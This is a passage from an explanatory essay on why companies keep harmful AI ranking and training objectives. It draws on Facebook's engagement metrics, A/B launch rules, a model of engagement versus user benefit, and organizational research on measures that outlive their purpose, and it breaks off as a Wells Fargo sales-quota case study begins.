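# Why organizations keep harmful AI objectives after the harm is known

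## How a company sets the target of an AI system

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, a Facebook manager, asked the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to remove a boost that the news feed's software gave to posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Company researchers had found that false and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts, and early tests on health and civic posts suggested that removing the boost would slow the spread of falsehoods. Stepanov told colleagues in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (quoted in Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the company's weighted count of comments, reshares and similar acts.

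An AI system's target, or objective, is the quantity that its engineers build it to increase. Most targets are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a count of comments may stand in for friendship. Lock-in occurs when a target stays in use after people who could change it have evidence that it does harm. Organizational research has several theories of why measures stay in use after they stop serving their purpose. These theories are easier to judge once it is clear where a company's target is set, which is usually in more than one place.

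### From the mission to the bonus

A company starts with a mission. Zuckerberg presented the 2018 redesign of Facebook's feed as a way to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. A company can't read well-being from its server logs, so it has to pick a proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix and similar firms choose what to measure. Managers name a "north star", such as long-term user retention or revenue, which is a business result rather than a measure of well-being. Short experiments can hardly detect changes in retention, so managers decide by a quicker and more sensitive measure, such as engagement (recorded user activity, including time spent, clicks, comments, shares and return visits). A change that raises engagement may not raise the north star, even when the two correlate strongly.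 Heavy users tend to stay, but getting someone to use the product more doesn't necessarily make them stay.

Engineers then write the proxy into the software. A ranking system predicts what each user will do with each item and orders the items by a weighted score, roughly

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where P is a predicted probability and the weights w express how much the company values each act. Real systems often add hundreds of further terms, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In a chatbot the training reward does the same job: a number attached to each answer, which training pushes the model to raise.

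The company then runs an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of the product and compares what they do. Netflix runs thousands a year. A launch rule specifies which results allow or block a change. It usually includes guardrails, which are measures that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves others. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from Spotify, in which a change is meant to increase minutes of music played. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music does not grow at podcasts' expense, and the team also monitors the share of users whose app crashes. In the advertising auction of *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a new policy must keep clicks plus ten times conversions at or above 97 percent of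 the old level, and people chose both the weight of ten and the 97 percent limit.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, from the top down, at which a platform can "maximize" something: company-wide goals, team goals over six to twelve months, launch criteria in tests lasting a week or two, and the weights in the ranking score. Teams often measure progress on their half-year goals against a holdout, a group of users who never received the new features.

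Pay is the last part of how a company sets the target. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that reviews and salaries at Facebook depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance from above. In *Facebook culture described as 'cult-like', review process blamed* (2019), more than a dozen former employees said the review system pushed people to ship features that raised engagement without much thought for long-term effects. Until early 2019, Facebook judged staff on user growth and revenue, among other things, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to link employee bonuses to progress on social issues*. It then announced bonus goals that included tackling misinformation, but the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2019) that there was no easy formula for measuring progress on them. Goals that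 can't be measured probably influence staff less than goals that are charted daily. In December 2019, people close to the company told BuzzFeed News that growth metrics were still key criteria for reviews and pay, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety*.

Individual employees still have a lot of money at stake. Angelo (2026) reports in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* that under the review system Meta, Facebook's parent company, introduced for 2026, about 70 percent of staff can expect 115 percent of their base bonus, around 3 percent get no bonus, and the very best get up to 300 percent.

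### Why one change is never enough

If a company concludes that comments are a bad target, an engineer can lower the weight on predicted comments in an afternoon. The A/B test will then show fewer comments, which counts as a regression under the existing launch rule. If the company launches the change anyway, the team that owns comments misses its half-year goal, which counts against its members in their performance reviews. For the new target to last, the company has to replace the proxy, retrain the prediction models, reset the thresholds, rewrite the goals and tell managers to reward different results.

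An episode from 2020 shows how the launch rule can preserve the old target without any executive having to defend it. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and staff trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and demote those posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) quotes the internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning the number of times users opened Facebook. The team tried again with a weaker demotion spread over more posts. More objectionable material stayed in the feed, sessions held steady, and the company approved that version. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", which leaves open that time spent was one of the reasons.

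Guardrails could in principle protect users as well as sessions, but much depends on how precisely a company can measure each. *Neutral Is Not Free*, by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026), criticizes a common rule for "neutral" launches, such as code migrations, which aim to leave the metrics unchanged. The rule passes a change if the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) includes zero. For example, a small test that estimates a 2 percent loss with a standard error of 1.5 points gives an interval from about −4.9 to +0.9 percent, so the change passes. A huge test that estimates a 0.1 percent loss with a standard error of 0.04 points gives an interval entirely below zero, so the change fails. The paper proposes computing the expected loss instead, which is the chance of harm times its average size if it occurs. That is about 2.1 percent for the first change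 and about 0.1 percent for the second. With a blocking threshold of 1 percent, which matched an expert committee's verdicts on 17 past experiments, the first change would be blocked and the second would pass.

Statistical noise can also hide harm to users. Companies can count sessions precisely from logs, but they measure distress and regret through surveys, which are noisy. An internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues called sentiment measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". So even if no one is indifferent to the harm, a harmful feature can pass because tests don't detect the harm, while the remedy fails because they do detect a small drop in engagement.

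Guardrails also have exceptions. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommendation system run partly by AI agents. One agent reads the test results and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A change that breaches a guardrail goes to human review, where it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough.

Developers of AI products use much the same methods. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, write in *From More to Better* that rare but damaging model failures may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves. They disagreed about how to manage the growing number of evaluations, and some wanted to tie each one to overall goals such as long-term retention and revenue. They also point out that no sample size can make up for tasks a test doesn't cover. A two-week test of a coding agent may cover routine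 debugging but provide no data on moving whole codebases, which users turn to later.

### Why behaviour stands in for wishes

Platforms can collect clicks and viewing time from every user immediately and for free. Some also ask users what they want, but a survey reaches only a small fraction of them, so the company must predict everyone else's answers. One platform at a 2024 workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. At most a few percent of users use controls such as "see less like this".

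Algorithmic feeds help companies make money by keeping people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, over three months those users' time on the platform fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Advertisers pay to reach people during that time, and they supplied nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue that year.

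Short tests also make behavioural proxies look more reliable than they are. Facebook once left a random group of users without some of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that based launch decisions on two-week tests would have counted the quality terms as harmful to engagement.

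Underneath all this lies an assumption that economists call revealed preference: what people choose shows what they want.

### A model in which more use can mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when users' behavior doesn't reflect what they want. They model a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

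The user in the model has two decision-makers. The reflective one ("system 2") gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q; otherwise it is done and gets no value from further items. The impulsive one ("system 1") reacts faster. With probability p, an item tempts system 1 to continue, and the user goes on to the next item whether or not system 2 is done.

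A session therefore has two stretches. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that the impulsive side may keep the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W. Adding up:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether. Now set W = 1 and v = 2 and compare three feeds.

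| Feed | q | p | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An A/B test against the original feed would show sessions 60 percent longer for either new feed, so the platform could not tell from session length which one cuts the user's benefit by more than half and which one raises it by more than half. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where a session lasts ten items and the benefit is zero. Past that point the user quits. Return visits give little warning in this model, because the user keeps coming back as long as the benefit is above zero.

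The problem can occur even when users don't act on impulse. An earlier draft by Kleinberg and colleagues gives the example of someone looking for a video on how to pair earphones with a phone. Poor videos lead to a longer session than one good video would.

The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of actual platforms. It also assumes that people's real wishes are the ones they hold on reflection, and a critic could fairly ask who gets to decide what a person really wanted. The model does not treat engagement as always harmful, because more use does mean more benefit when content doesn't tempt people to overuse it. It is useful for studying lock-in because it separates why a company adopts a harmful target from why it keeps one, which critics of platforms tend to confuse. A company can adopt such a target in good faith, but keeping it after better evidence has arrived needs a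 different explanation.

### Unknown, disputed and accepted harm

A company that sets a harmful target without noticing the harm has made a mistake that research can remedy. Hao acknowledges that Facebook may not have known at first about the effects of maximizing engagement. By 2016 the company was studying them, and its researcher Monica Lee reported that 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendation tools.

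Often the evidence exists but people interpret it differently. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign, assigning them at random to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Over six months, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A reader could call the 1.5-degree change trivial, or could count it as two and a half years' worth of polarization, since the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Earlier experiments run with Meta found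 no effect on polarization, though such studies don't capture how publishers would respond if the whole platform changed. An executive who doubted in good faith that engagement ranking polarizes people could have cited respectable evidence.

Lock-in is clearest where the people in charge have acknowledged the harm, in words or by their actions. In spring 2020, Facebook had already removed the reshare boost for civic and health posts. That decision is hard to explain unless somebody with authority believed the boost was doing damage. The dispute that followed was about what the company would give up to remove it elsewhere.

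Four questions make it possible to compare cases as far apart as a bank's sales quotas and a chatbot's training:

1. What quantity did the company optimize?
2. Who knew of the harm, and when?
3. What stopped the change?
4. What, if anything, changed the target?

Dates matter as much as names, because a warning that arrives after the company has dropped the target is not evidence for or against lock-in. The last question is what can force or persuade a company to change a target, such as a lawsuit, a regulator, advertisers, users or its own staff.

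### What internal documents can prove

Most evidence of who knew comes from documents that the company never meant to publish. A leaked memo is good evidence of what its author believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what the author's superiors believed or whether they read it. Even the Stepanov memo is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said.

Journalists choose which leaked files to write about, and files that contradict their story get less attention. *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) describes one such file, about an internal experiment in which Facebook switched off the ranking algorithm for some users. Those users hid 50 percent more posts and engaged less, but Facebook earned more from them, apparently because they scrolled past more advertisements while looking for something worth reading. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that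 Facebook ranks by engagement purely for the money. Sources and publishers have interests too. BuzzFeed's chief executive, whose complaint about divisive posts circulated inside Facebook, ran a business that depended on Facebook traffic. The owner of The Wall Street Journal, which published the files, had a commercial agreement to supply Facebook with news.

Court exhibits have firmer dates and authorship, and the opposing side can object to a forgery, but lawyers choose them to help win the case. In its 2023 suit against Meta, Massachusetts quoted an internal finding that 0.72 percent of people turned on a setting that hides like counts, while 35 percent left it on when it was the default. The quotation shows that Meta had measured how much the default affected use of the setting, but not what the rest of the document recommended.

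Witnesses can explain reasons that documents leave out, and they can be punished for lying under oath. But they also forget things, and they have reputations and sometimes claims of their own to protect. People interviewed anonymously are not under oath. A former researcher told Hao that the team had proposed no longer maximizing engagement alone for users who showed signs of depression. A Facebook spokesperson replied that she could find no documentation of the proposal, which doesn't establish whether the team made it.

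A company's statements are reliable evidence of its official position and when it took it, but much less reliable on its motives. They carry the most weight when they concede something, more than a critic's paraphrase would. For example, in 2021 Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said the company was reducing its reliance on engagement for sensitive categories such as politics because the downsides outweighed the benefits.

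All four kinds of record are biased toward cases where a company kept a bad target, because a company that notices one and quietly replaces it leaves little for its staff to leak or for anyone to sue over. The records can show that lock-in happens and by what steps, but not how common it is.

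## What research on organizations says about measures that outlive their purpose

Leaked memos and court exhibits show what one company did, but not what it would have done under a different bonus scheme or boss. Researchers can vary such things in an experiment or a mathematical model, but with less realism, since the subjects in experiments are often students or online volunteers imagining that they run a company.

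Some research on organizations explains how a measure replaces the goal it stood for, and some explains why organizations keep the measure after someone points out the damage.

### Rules and rewards

The classic account is a 1940 essay on bureaucracies by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An office that handles thousands of cases needs officials who behave predictably, so it encourages them to feel strongly about following the rules. The feeling is often stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Over time, officials become devoted to the rules themselves instead of their purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. The same devotion that makes an office efficient in general makes it fail in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

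Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew with Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen, because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. He had spent the expedition on a ship flying the American flag and at a base in territory that Americans had claimed.

Careers strengthen the habit, because pensions, yearly raises and promotion by seniority all reward officials who conform. But Merton thought self-interest alone was too simple an explanation for resistance to change. Officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that other people impose on it. Those who remain attached to the rules seldom fully see that the rules are failing. Engineers at a software company, by contrast, compete for bonuses and don't simply wait for seniority. That probably makes them less attached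 to procedure and more attached to whatever number the bonus depends on.

The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 essay, that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, often to the near exclusion of everything else. One insurance company gave outstanding workers a 5 percent raise, ordinary workers 4 percent and grossly negligent ones 3 percent. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the company got good attendance rather than the good work it had hoped for.

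Another of Kerr's examples is weaker than it looks. In Broward County, Florida, a psychiatrist earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings that began and ended there in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have caused that, but people presumably start such proceedings when someone already seems incapacitated, and Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), later researchers who used Kerr's essay increasingly equated the reward system with pay plans and neglected the other ways a company shapes behavior.

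Two "laws" often come up in discussions of AI targets. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote soon afterwards that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Both laws describe how a measure goes bad, but not whether the organization will then get rid of it.

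### An employee with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom build a mathematical model of an employer who wants several things from one employee. The employee decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer can't see effort, only imprecise signals of some of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those signals. The employee dislikes risk, and enjoys work up to a point, so some work gets done without any bonus. Effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome. The employer knows what each task is worth to the business, including one it can't measure.

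Suppose an engineer divides effort between raising engagement (m), which the company measures, and checking for harm (u), which it doesn't. Let the engineer's personal cost be

cost = ½m² + ½u² + ½mu − 6(m + u)

The final term is the satisfaction of working, and the term in mu makes the two tasks compete. If the company pays a bonus b per unit of m, the engineer adds effort to each task until the extra cost equals the extra pay:

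m + ½u − 6 = b

u + ½m − 6 = 0

Solving the two equations gives m = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3. With no bonus, the engineer puts 4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 3 raises measured effort to 8 and lowers the effort spent checking for harm to 2. With a bonus of 6, measured effort reaches 12, triple its level without a bonus, and nobody is checking for harm.

If the signal is exact, the employer's best bonus equals the value of a unit of measured work minus half the value of a unit of unmeasured work. The half comes from how strongly the tasks compete in this example. If engagement work is worth 4 and checking is worth 2, the best bonus is 3. If checking turns out to be worth 8, the best bonus is zero. Noise in the signal lowers a positive bonus, because the employer has to compensate the engineer for risk.

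Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for employees who can move their attention freely between tasks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even to employees who don't mind risk, because any bonus for the measured part would draw all their attention to it. They use this to explain why critics of paying teachers by test scores might prefer a flat salary.

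Some evidence suggests that employers act this way. At the time, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force. These patterns fit the model, but they could have other causes. Large technology companies don't obviously fit. Meta's top multiplier of 300 percent of base bonus is a strong incentive for staff whose work has effects that are hard to measure.

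The model also implies that an organization could keep the bonus and put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable tasks in another. Many platforms have separate safety teams. But if a safety team needs the growth team's consent to launch anything, the growth team's bonus still affects which safety changes launch.

The model does not fully explain lock-in, because its employer responds to evidence. When the employer learns that checking is worth 8 and not 2, it cuts the bonus to zero, which ends the problem. The bonus would survive only if the employer failed to take in the evidence, could not act on it, or the harm fell on others.

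### When people forget what the number stands for

The insurance workers in Kerr's example presumably knew that attendance wasn't the same as good work. Accounting researchers have studied how people can stop noticing this kind of difference and treat a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure, which they call surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for improving customer satisfaction may come to think that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction.

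*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments that compared paying managers on one measure of a strategy with paying them on several. Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, was more common with the single measure. The researchers had predicted this on the theory that people tend to replace a hard question with an easier one, and that a single measure makes this easy to do. Wells Fargo similarly replaced one standard with various customer-focused measures after its sales scandal, according to NC State's *Preventing metrics from replacing your strategy*.

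*Making your numbers*, a magazine article from the consultancy Roland Berger about the work of Bill Tayler, one of the three researchers, reports a later finding that people focus on a number once they know someone is collecting it, even without an incentive. If that holds outside the laboratory, removing engagement from the bonus formula would achieve less than Kerr would expect, because employees would still see the engagement chart every Monday.

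Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped choose a strategy were less prone to surrogation. To their surprise, they found no such benefit from deliberating about the strategy without choosing it. This suggests that discussion alone may not be enough to cure a company's metric fixation. It also suggests that an engineer who receives a target from above is more likely to confuse it with the goal than the executive who chose the strategy behind it.

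*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared people's brain activity as they processed phrases describing measures or strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for the measures. People who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less, which the researchers took as support for the view that thinking harder helps. This seems to conflict with the finding on deliberation, but the imaging result is a correlation, and people who think harder of their own accord may differ from people whose company has them deliberate.

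*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested whether a flexible measurement system reduces surrogation. The experiment, set in product innovation, compared flexible and inflexible systems in stable and fast-changing business environments. Flexibility reduced surrogation significantly when the environment was more dynamic and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. Social media and AI companies surely work under those conditions. Their systems also look flexible, with new metrics every half-year, but a company can constantly revise its lesser metrics without ever changing the top one.

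All this research concerns how readily people confuse a measure with a strategy. It does not address whether they would keep the measure after a colleague showed them it was hurting people. The best-known experiment on that question is much older.

### Defending a past decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had about 240 people imagine they were in charge of a company's finances. Some chose which of two product lines should get an extra $10 million for development. The others read that someone else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two lines. People put far more into a failing line when they had picked it themselves.

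Escalation of commitment is continued investment in a failing course of action. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which failure threatens people's sense of their own competence and they invest more in the hope of proving the original choice right. On this account, an executive who picked engagement as a target would defend it more strongly after bad news than a colleague who had no part in picking it.

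Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising line. However, Staw had asked the people responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it, and the Polish team dropped this step because it might have affected memory. If self-justification drives the effect, the omission could matter a good deal. The team also lists earlier attempts with mixed results, including one that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. A later preregistered repeat, whose researchers fixed their plan in advance, found partial support for Staw, as reported in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of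 Commitment* (2025). The effect probably exists in some settings, but claiming that it occurs in a particular boardroom requires evidence from that boardroom.

Putting someone new in charge can reduce commitment to a failing plan, but the successor may still be influenced by the effort others have put into it. *Vicarious entrapment* lists several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* describes four preregistered experiments, with 1,481 participants, which found that people stick with a plan because of effort somebody else has put into it. In one experiment, another person's effort influenced participants more than their own. The researchers suspect that social expectations are responsible.

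In a doctoral dissertation, *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (2026), Mattei argues from three preregistered studies that people persist to protect their reputations and relationships, and that escalation fades once the audience or the obligation disappears. If so, a chief executive who announced a target publicly has more to lose by dropping it than one who set it privately. A quiet internal review might also do more to get a target dropped than a public campaign, because public criticism creates an audience.

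The surrogation experiments found that helping to choose a strategy makes people less likely to mistake the measure for the goal, but Staw's result suggests it may also make them more determined to stand by their choice. A company could therefore have junior staff who believe in the measure and senior staff who know its limits but defend it anyway.

### Measures that wear out

Most of these theories imply that measures last too long. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued in 1994 that measures tend to decay and that organizations keep replacing them. Their "performance paradox" is the weak correlation that develops between performance and the indicators meant to track it. van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarize the four processes behind it:

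- Performance really does improve, until nearly everyone scores well and the indicator can't pick out the bad performers.
- People learn what the indicator covers and work on that alone, or manipulate it.
- The organization replaces its weak performers with better ones, which shrinks the differences among those who remain.
- Managers ignore the differences that are left.

Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service manipulated a measure of waiting times. The service had set a two-year limit on the wait for an operation, and the average recorded wait fell. But the recorded wait began only at the first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations, so patients waited as long as before.

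An indicator can also make good work look bad. The percentage of crimes that the Dutch police solved fell while they were arresting more offenders and prosecutors were taking more of them to court. One reason was that more people were committing offenses in groups, which lowered the number of crimes solved per arrest.

Meyer (2003) concludes in *The running down of performance measures* that managers must keep examining their measures and replenishing them as they deteriorate. A measure deteriorates in this sense when it can no longer separate good performance from bad. This conclusion seems to predict against lock-in, which may be right for many measures. But harm to outsiders doesn't necessarily stop a measure from separating good performance from bad, so the prediction may not hold for harmful measures.

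The definition of good performance also matters. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), Meyer defines a firm's economic performance as the cash it has yet to earn, discounted to its present value. Nobody can observe future cash, so every measure is second best, and a good measure is one that predicted economic performance in the past. By that standard, a count of user sessions that reliably predicts advertising revenue is a good measure, even if pursuing it harms users.

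Engagement also stays informative as a measure because A/B tests on millions of users will keep detecting tiny differences for as long as the company runs them. Scores for hospitals or salespeople can all bunch near the top of a scale, and so can scores on a benchmark with a maximum of 100. The performance paradox therefore predicts that organizations will replace benchmarks often but keep using engagement for a long time.

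### Why nobody switches alone

Economists use the term path dependence when early choices narrow later ones because a choice becomes more beneficial as more people make it. Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it.

The same can happen inside a company. Suppose six teams all use an old metric. Each team gets 1 point of benefit from the metric itself, plus 1 for every other team that uses it, because they can compare results and share tools. A better metric gives 3 points, plus 1 for every other team that uses it. While everyone uses the old metric, each team gets 6 points, and a team that switched alone would get 3. If all six switched, they would get 8 each, but no team has a reason to go first. Once two teams have switched, every other team gains by following, since it would get 5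 points from the new metric and 4 from the old one.

All six teams in this example could agree that the old metric is worse and still keep it, because no one can move two or more of them at once. None of them is confused, proud or greedy. Path dependence therefore suggests orders from the top and outside deadlines as remedies.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard example in 1990. They found that the evidence that rival layouts were faster was thin and came partly from the inventor of one of them. They also argued that lasting mistakes of this kind should be rare, because if people know that a better option exists and that switching is worthwhile, someone can profit by arranging the switch. This objection is strong inside a company, where a chief executive can order the change, but much weaker when the people who would gain are users, who have no part in the decision.

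### Warnings that stop on the way up

A chief executive can order a change only after hearing of the problem. Kerr's list of common follies includes hoping for candor and early bad news while rewarding good news, true or not, and agreement with the boss. Even mild filtering adds up. If each of four managers in a chain has a 70 percent chance of passing on a warning, the chance that it reaches the top is about 24 percent.

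In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument.

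Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had followed the rules, rejecting the common view that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Under those rules, each level of the hierarchy received a shorter and tidier summary than the level below it. Schedule pressure had its effect earlier, by shaping what everyone regarded as reasonable. A company might come to accept increasing harm in the same way if each new report looked only slightly worse than one it had already accepted.

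Technology companies employ people whose job is to raise such warnings. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed staff responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The staff struggled to get ethics prioritized in companies focused on product launches, and found it hard to quantify in companies that measure success with numbers. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so someone who had persuaded one product manager might soon have to persuade another. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds. Interviews can't establish how often a warning changes a product, and staff who feel ignored may be more willing to be interviewed. Still, the barriers they describe would exist even under executives with good intentions.

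### Mistaken belief and deliberate profit

Most of the theories so far are generous to the people in charge, describing them as confused, proud, trapped or uninformed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* objects that writing that blames metrics casts top managers as "innocent victims", and that this amounts to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. Kerr would have agreed in part, since his list of causes includes hypocrisy, in which the rewarder may be getting the behavior they want while claiming to want something else.

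In the two-task model, a company could keep a harmful target without making a mistake. Suppose again that a unit of checking for harm is worth 8, with 6 going to users and only 2 to the company. The company's best bonus for engagement is then 3, just as it was before anyone knew of the harm. New research on users doesn't change this bonus, because the loss it reveals falls on other people. A regulator or court that made the company bear the other 6 would reduce the best bonus to zero.

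This gives a way, at least in principle, to tell mistaken belief from deliberate profit-seeking. Executives who keep a target because they misunderstand it should change course when they see good evidence, while those who keep it for the money already accept the evidence and will change course when keeping it becomes less profitable. The theories also differ on what the records of a case should contain and which interventions should work.

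| Explanation | What the records should show | What should change the target |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Staff defend the metric with pride and resist outsiders' changes | Newcomers with no attachment to it, or a redesign by the staff themselves |
| Badly designed rewards | Staff doubt the metric in private and pursue it anyway | A new bonus formula, with quick results |
| Surrogation | Staff use the metric and the goal as if they were the same thing | Several measures, and a say for staff in choosing the strategy |
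| Escalation of commitment | The person who chose the target defends it hardest, most of all after bad news | A successor with no ties to the choice, or a private review |
| Performance paradox | The company drops metrics when scores bunch together, whether or not they do harm | Loss of the metric's power to tell good from bad |
| Path dependence | Many teams agree that the target is bad, and changes by single teams fail | An order or a deadline that moves several teams at once |
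| Blocked warnings | Warnings exist lower down and are missing or softened at the top | A leak, an outside audit or a direct line to the board |
| Deliberate profit-seeking | Leaders accept that the harm is real and discuss what a remedy would cost | Fines, lawsuits, or the loss of advertisers or users |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. An executive who writes a memo about lost revenue may also believe in good faith that the product does more good than harm. Different explanations can also apply to different people in the same organization. For example, engineers may mistake the metric for the mission while the finance department knows exactly how much revenue it brings in.

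The timing of a company's response helps to separate these explanations. If a company receives a clear internal finding, does nothing for two years, and then acts within weeks of an advertiser boycott, ignorance at the top is a poor explanation for the delay, provided that someone at the top had read the finding. If the company acts soon after a new chief executive arrives, with no change in the law or the market, escalation looks more likely.

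Lawsuits are the hardest form of pressure to interpret because they have several effects at once. A lawsuit could cost the company money, puts internal research in front of directors who may never have seen it, and sets deadlines for every team to comply. If a company changes its target after being sued, it may have kept the old one to protect its profits, or its leaders may have learned something from their own documents.

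## Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, gave its branch staff sales quotas so high that thousands of employees broke the law or misled customers to meet them. In 2004 an investigator inside the bank recommended that it consider reducing or abolishing the quotas. The bank abolished them in 2016. The case involves no AI, but the public record covers it from the early warnings to the penalties that came after the quotas ended.

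Most of the record comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) and the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020). The bank's independent directors published the first after their lawyers had interviewed 100 people, and the bank accepted the second as true. The directors were investigating events from their own time on the board, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had largely ignored the board's central role. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a firm that advises shareholders had recommended votes against all four directors who led the investigation. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and appears in the prosecutors' statement as "Executive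 A", takes much of the blame in both documents. On her lawyers' advice, she declined to be interviewed by the directors.

### From products per household to a branch quota

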